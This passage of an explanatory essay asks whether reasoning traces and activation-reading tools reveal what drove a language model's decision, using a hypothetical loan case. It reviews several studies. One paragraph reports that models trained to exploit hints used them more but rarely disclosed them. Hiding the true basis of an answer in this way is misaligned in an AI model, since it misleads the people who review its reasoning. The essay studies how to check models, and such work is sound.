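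The loan decision is more like the hint than a long calculation. A postcode could influence a language model's answer as quickly as a professor's opinion, and the model could then write several sensible paragraphs about income and debt instead. A trace would be more informative for a task that requires written steps, such as working out an applicant's repayments over 25 years under changing interest rates. Even then, the trace is guaranteed only to contain the necessary information in some form, and the scrambled traces show that a reader may not be able to follow it.

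An incomplete trace can still be useful. If it gives the applicant's postcode as the reason the model rejected him, the officer has a strong reason to look again, but if it omits the postcode, she has only weaker evidence that the postcode played no part. Suppose the postcode decides 20 per cent of recommendations, and the trace mentions it in 70 per cent of those cases and never in the others. When the trace doesn't mention the postcode, the chance that it decided the case falls from 20 per cent to 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or about 7 per cent. If the trace mentions the postcode in only 25 per cent of the cases it decides, that chance is still about 16 per cent.

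The bank would have to measure the disclosure rate for its own model, and training can change that rate. Young describes an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which training rewarded models for answers that exploited hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

### What readers do with traces

People find long traces hard to use. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace and work out their causes. Participants complained about length and repetition, and several lost track of which conclusion followed from which premise when the model went back to correct itself. They looked for errors in different places, such as the opening plan or passages where the model repeated itself. Some searched the web to check individual claims.

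The researchers then built a tool that splits a trace into steps, looks up factual claims online, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It also draws the links between steps, so a reader can see which other steps depend on a mistaken one. In interviews, 16 people said the tool helped them find errors. Interviews can't measure how many more wrong answers people would reject with the tool, but it could make traces easier to check.

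Palod and colleagues ran a controlled trial to test whether traces help people judge answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

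| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers but the same share of wrong ones, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. Only the rationale increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than 4 points. Each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain both that increase and the 7-point reduction from seeing arguments on both sides.

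Palod and colleagues favour showing both sides, which is similar to giving evidence for and against each option, as in the previous section. In this trial, this approach did no better overall than showing the raw trace. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge about 69 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 65 per cent with both sides.

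Readers called the trace helpful in only 56.5 per cent of responses, compared with 83 per cent for the rationale, although the model wrote only the trace while working towards its answer. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. They had some reason to do so, since the published figures imply that about 56 per cent of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. A confusing trace may therefore be a weak warning that the model was struggling, which a polished rationale would hide, but readers relied on it far more than the difference in error rates justified.

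In another study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning that contained errors. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. They often missed errors of omission, perhaps because readers fill in an unstated step without realising it.

### Translating internal activity into language

Researchers have also tried methods that don't rely on what the model writes. While a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold the model's intermediate results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In principle, someone could give such a model the activations from a loan decision and ask whether they contain information about the applicant's ethnicity.

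Researchers check the oracles with questions whose answers they already know, for example about instructions hidden from the oracle. Correct answers can still be misleading because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The officer would then learn what was in the file, which she can read herself, but not how the model used it.

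A newer method does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, trained two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*. The other sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average value of

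‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out important information, the second model can't recover the numbers. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

A good reconstruction does not prove that every statement in the description is true, so the researchers also used other checks. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model then ended the line with a word that fitted the edited description, which is evidence that the original description had captured information the model was using.

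Another check involved an early version of the model that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before any Russian appeared in the output. This suggested a hypothesis that the researchers confirmed independently by finding faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

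Descriptions also contain false details: one might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. A different training objective kept the benefit and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

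The loan officer needs to know whether such a description can show what caused a recommendation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with a version of the hint experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. In some cases the square caused the mistake, and in others the model gave the same wrong answer without it. Another language model read the description of the activations at the last square and estimated whether the square had caused the mistake.

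Early in training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would have done if the question had been different, but then they stopped improving. Feeding in more layers and more of the earlier text, and rewarding accurate claims, improved most of the other abilities that the researchers tested but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would have responded to a different question. The descriptions were better at revealing what the model had picked up from a text. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately with the descriptions than with the essay itself, for almost every wording of the question.

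Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which examined unexpected behaviour from ordinary use. They changed parts of a prompt, ran the model again, and recorded how often the behaviour still occurred. They counted a claim that a particular edit matters as true if the edit changed this rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. AI agents then had to tell true claims from false ones. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.
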